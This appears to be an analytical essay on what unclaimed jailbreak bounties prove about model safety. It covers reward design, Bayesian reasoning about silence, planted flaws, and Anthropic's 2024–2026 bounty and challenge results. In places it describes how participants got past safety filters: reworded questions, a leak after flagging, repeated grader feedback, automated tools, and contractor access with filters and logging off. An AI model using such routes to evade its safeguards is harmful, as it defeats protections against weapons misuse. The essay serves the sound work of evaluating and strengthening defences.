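An unclaimed reward is good evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak only if capable people searched hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists. If bounty participants had a 48% chance of finding it, an unclaimed reward lowers the probability that it exists to 34%, but if nobody searched, the probability stays at 50%. Participants in one of Anthropic's bounty trials made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty found some.

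### The price of a flaw

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a product's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. To estimate this, a company offers the same reward for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. The argument is that if nobody claims a $50,000 reward, nobody can find a flaw for less, because anyone who could would have taken the money.

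A company could also test a rival's product by buying a flaw in it. If the company pays $20,000, the product's cost to break is at most $20,000. Schechter suggests that a trusted third party confirm the purchase without telling the rival what the flaw is, since the comparison holds only until the rival fixes it. With jailbreaks, this secrecy would leave a dangerous weakness unfixed so that the company could advertise the comparison. A buyer that serves the whole industry, such as 0DIN, could instead publish the prices it pays and still warn the makers.

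An unclaimed reward is a less reliable lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak than Schechter's argument implies. In the earlier invented example of the entry threshold, the cheapest search costs $12,500 and succeeds half the time, so someone with that cost would spend an average of $25,000 per jailbreak. Yet when ten people are invited, a $50,000 prize goes unclaimed 52% of the time. The ten may include nobody with costs that low, and those who do search may fail.

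### A reward that rises until someone claims it

A company that starts its reward at $50,000 may pay that much for a flaw someone would have reported for $5,000. To avoid this, Schechter proposes starting low and raising the reward over time. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analyses this as a Dutch auction in reverse, where the price rises until somebody sells instead of falling until somebody buys. After each valid report, the reward drops back to its starting level. In Ozment's example, a reward that starts at $250 reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a claim, and the software maker advertises the figure to customers.

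Someone who finds a jailbreak can wait for the reward to rise before reporting it, and an outsider watching the reward rise would think the model was getting safer. For example, with invented figures, the reward might start at $5,000 and rise by $100 a day, and someone might find a jailbreak on the first day. If there is a 1% chance each day that another person will report it first, the finder does best to wait 50 days, until the reward reaches about $10,000 and the expected daily loss equals the $100 gain. If the daily chance is only 0.25%, the finder waits until the reward reaches about $40,000, which takes almost a year.

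Ozment accepts that a rising reward may not be useful if people rarely find the same flaws, which may be the case for universal jailbreaks of well-defended models. Ozment also finds the case for an auction clearer before a product's release. That timing has a further advantage for jailbreaks, because a finder who holds back a jailbreak of an unreleased model leaves no public users exposed.

Even when someone claims the reward, its size can overstate the cost of finding a jailbreak. If finding one would cost the best researcher $4,000 and the next best $15,000, the first can safely wait until the reward rises to nearly $15,000. An attacker as skilled as the first researcher would still need to spend only $4,000.

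Misjudging duplicates can make the reward too low or too high. Each paid report resets the reward, so a finder who passes off variants of one method as separate discoveries can keep it low and make the model look weak. A company that wrongly rejects reports as duplicates lets the reward keep rising and makes the model look strong. Ozment wants a trusted third party to judge reports and hold the prize money, partly because the company could otherwise have an accomplice report a planted flaw to lower a large reward.

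Finders might also agree to report nothing until the reward is high enough. Ozment's defence is to keep the number of testers secret, so no group can be sure it includes every tester. But outsiders need that number to judge what an unclaimed reward means. The third party could publish the number after the auction ends.

### What silence proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of silence on a belief. Let *π* be the probability, before the bounty, that a universal jailbreak exists, and *P* the chance that the bounty would find it if it does. If nobody reports one, the probability becomes

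*π*(1 − *P*) / [*π*(1 − *P*) + 1 − *π*].

With *π* at 0.5 and *P* at 0.48, this is 0.26/0.76, or 0.34. The table also shows the result for someone who was 90% sure that a jailbreak existed.

| Chance that the bounty would find it | Belief after silence, starting from 50% | Belief after silence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 25% | 43% | 87% |
| 48% | 34% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
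| 99% | 1% | 8% |

In the entry model, if a jailbreak exists, a $50,000 bounty has a 48% chance of finding it with ten people invited and an 80% chance with an unlimited crowd. In either case, an unclaimed reward would do little to reassure someone who was initially 90% sure that a jailbreak existed. Lowering that person's estimate to 5% would require a bounty with a 99.4% chance of finding the jailbreak.

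Starting from an even prior, a second round with no claims and the same 48% chance of success would lower the probability from 34% to 21%, but only if that chance did not depend on the first round's failure. If the same people return with the same methods, the second round may add almost no evidence.

Anthropic thinks that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anyone who agrees should start out close to 100% sure that a jailbreak exists, so an unclaimed reward can hardly change their mind about that. They can still learn from it how much searching it takes to find one.

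### Searchers who expect to fail

The 48% figure assumes that researchers are certain there is something to find. If they think the chance is 50%, nobody in the example searches for a $50,000 prize, so the absence of a claim leaves the probability at 50%. An observer who knew the prize but not how many researchers searched might wrongly lower it to 34%.

To restore the 48% chance, the company would have to offer $100,000. If nobody claims that prize, researchers become more pessimistic too, and getting them to search as much takes just under $150,000 in a second round and nearly $240,000 in a third. The company's expected payout stays at about $24,000 a round because each larger prize is less likely to be claimed. If the prize stays fixed, a model that gains a reputation for being secure may keep it because researchers have stopped searching, while attackers who value a jailbreak at far more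 than the prize may continue.

### Planting a flaw

Companies can also plant a flaw to attract doubtful researchers, who then know that there is at least one reward to win. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* shows that one planted flaw is enough and that it should be easy to find. Planting helps most when the company puts a high value on finding real flaws, when real flaws are likely to exist or when the prize budget is small.

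Suppose the company in the example keeps its $50,000 prize and adds a planted jailbreak worth $25,000 that everyone who searches will find. Researchers still think there is an even chance of a real jailbreak. With ten people invited, 1.7 search on average instead of none, and the chance of finding a real jailbreak, if there is one, rises from zero to 59%. Without the planted jailbreak, the company would need a prize of about $122,000 to reach 59%. The expected payout is about $36,000 either way, so planting mainly helps a company that cannot commit to such a large prize.

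The planted flaw also makes silence easier to interpret. If nobody reports the planted flaw, nobody searched, and the probability that a real jailbreak exists stays at 50%. If somebody reports the planted flaw but nobody reports a real jailbreak, the probability falls to 23%.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests using planted flaws to count active researchers and see how deeply they have probed. It also suggests that companies first read the reports from people who have found the planted flaw. Finding an easy flaw shows only that people took part, so to estimate the detection rate for hard jailbreaks, a company would have to plant several flaws about as hard to find as real ones. If participants found six out of ten, the estimated rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 88%. Harder flaws also attract fewer people.

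A software maker can plant a bug by changing some code and later changing it back. An AI company could weaken the filter on a test copy of its model so that one unusual approach gets through. It should do this only with a harmless secret, such as the murderer's name in the bookshop example, because nobody can be sure how many related approaches the change would let through. But getting the murderer's name does not show that someone could get past safeguards on biological weapons.

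Another option is to leave a real jailbreak, found by the company's own testers, open in the test copy while fixing it in the public model. This would test participants' skill more realistically, but they might learn a method that still works on other companies' models. That risk is probably too great for the most dangerous subjects.

The company also has to prove which flaw it planted. Otherwise, it could claim that a real discovery was the planted flaw and pay the smaller prize. It can do so by publishing a cryptographic hash of the planted flaw's description before the search begins and revealing the description afterwards.

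### Anthropic's 2024 bounty and 2025 challenge

For its 2024 bounty on universal jailbreaks, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants. It counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

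Anthropic estimates that participants spent 3,700 hours on the week-long public challenge of February 2025. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It counted 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the figure probably excludes people who tried but never passed a question.

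| | 2024 bounty | 2025 public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 passed the first question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The 2024 participants found partial jailbreaks, and nine reports contained answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial results, but it thinks many of the best-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, because participants had reworded the questions to be nearly harmless or obtained long answers that scored points through their length.

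Anthropic also reports that no jailbreak in 2024 answered more than five questions in full detail. This is weaker evidence, because the company paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so nobody had a financial reason to go further.

One 2024 report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an error that let participants receive a little more text after the filter flagged an answer, and didn't count it as a failure of the filter. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the filter alone, but an attacker would not care which part failed. The company has since said it treats jailbreaks caused by such errors as legitimate vulnerabilities.

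### Why the results differed

Greater effort does not explain the success of the public challenge. Participants spent about 11 hours per person who passed the first question, compared with about 26 per active participant in 2024. The four winning entrants did work much longer, each for at least 33 hours and for 50 on average.

The 2024 system was too strict to be useful as a product, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's users. A later version, which Anthropic built to block chemical-weapons information, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without filters. The public challenge was also about chemical weapons, so it probably tested something closer to this later version.

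Participants in the 2025 challenge also got much more feedback than those in the 2024 bounty. For most of the bounty, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try once more. In the challenge, they could use an automatic grader repeatedly, and those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such help, and that it left the filters unchanged all week but could update them during a real attack.

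Entry rules and money may have mattered too. Anyone could try the 2025 challenge, including people Anthropic might have turned away in 2024. The top prize rose from $15,000 to $20,000, though Anthropic announced the larger prize only on the third day. Anthropic changed all of these things at once, so the two results cannot show how much each one mattered.

### Later trials

Anthropic's May 2025 bounty used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first of the four systems in Anthropic's January 2026 paper guarded the same model, so some of the paper's results may come from that bounty. Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. In the paper, a weakness counts as high-risk if it produces answers with at least half the normal detail on more than five of the eight questions.

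| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Cheaper two-stage system for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The absence of a universal jailbreak in the last system is weak evidence that it is better than the first. If universal jailbreaks were as easy to find as in the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 of them on average, and none about 32% of the time. The same result for the third system looks much more convincing, because at the first system's rate, 569,000 attempts would produce none only about 4% of the time.

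But the third system was the one for which Anthropic's outside experts found universal jailbreaks. Their findings served the purpose of a planted flaw by showing that the bounty had missed existing jailbreaks. The lack of claims was still evidence that these jailbreaks were hard to find, since even the experts needed automated tools. The comparisons are also rough, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

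The American and British government institutes that test AI models have also developed a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It led the company to rethink the design of its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak.

### Bounty results as safety evidence

Companies can use a bounty's results to argue that a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites both the 2024 bounty and the public challenge, with participation figures. It warns that the released filters may be easier to get past than the ones participants tested, because they are smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests.

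Anthropic expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, but doesn't argue that none exist. It also thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one privately long before bounty participants or people who post jailbreaks online do. That depends on people continuing to search, so the company planned to track the number of active participants and look for black-market sales. If participation was too low or jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty paid, it might raise rewards or recruit more people.

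The company calculated that someone who finds a top-quality universal jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from its $26,000 reward, but this counts only successful searches. Participants averaged about $20 per estimated hour in the 2024 bounty and about $15 in the public challenge. These averages are a better guide for someone deciding whether to take part, unless they have good reason to think they are unusually skilled.

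A later risk report from Anthropic still lists the bounty among its protections and includes a section on evidence about universal jailbreaks. Such evidence is useful only if the company publishes how participants' hours were distributed as well as the total. The January 2026 paper estimates that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the newest system, but does not give the number of people. Seventeen people spending about 100 hours each would have had a reasonable chance of finding a jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find, but 170 people spending ten hours each probably would not.

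Participation data also need cleaning, because some people may have joined for free use of the model. Anthropic leaves out attempts by anyone whose queries its filters refused 5% of the time or less. A system card, a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests, should give these details if it cites an unclaimed reward as evidence.

An unclaimed bounty also provides no evidence about routes its participants cannot try, such as taking a job that gives unfiltered access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had used the company's models without those filters. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that employed the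 contractors.
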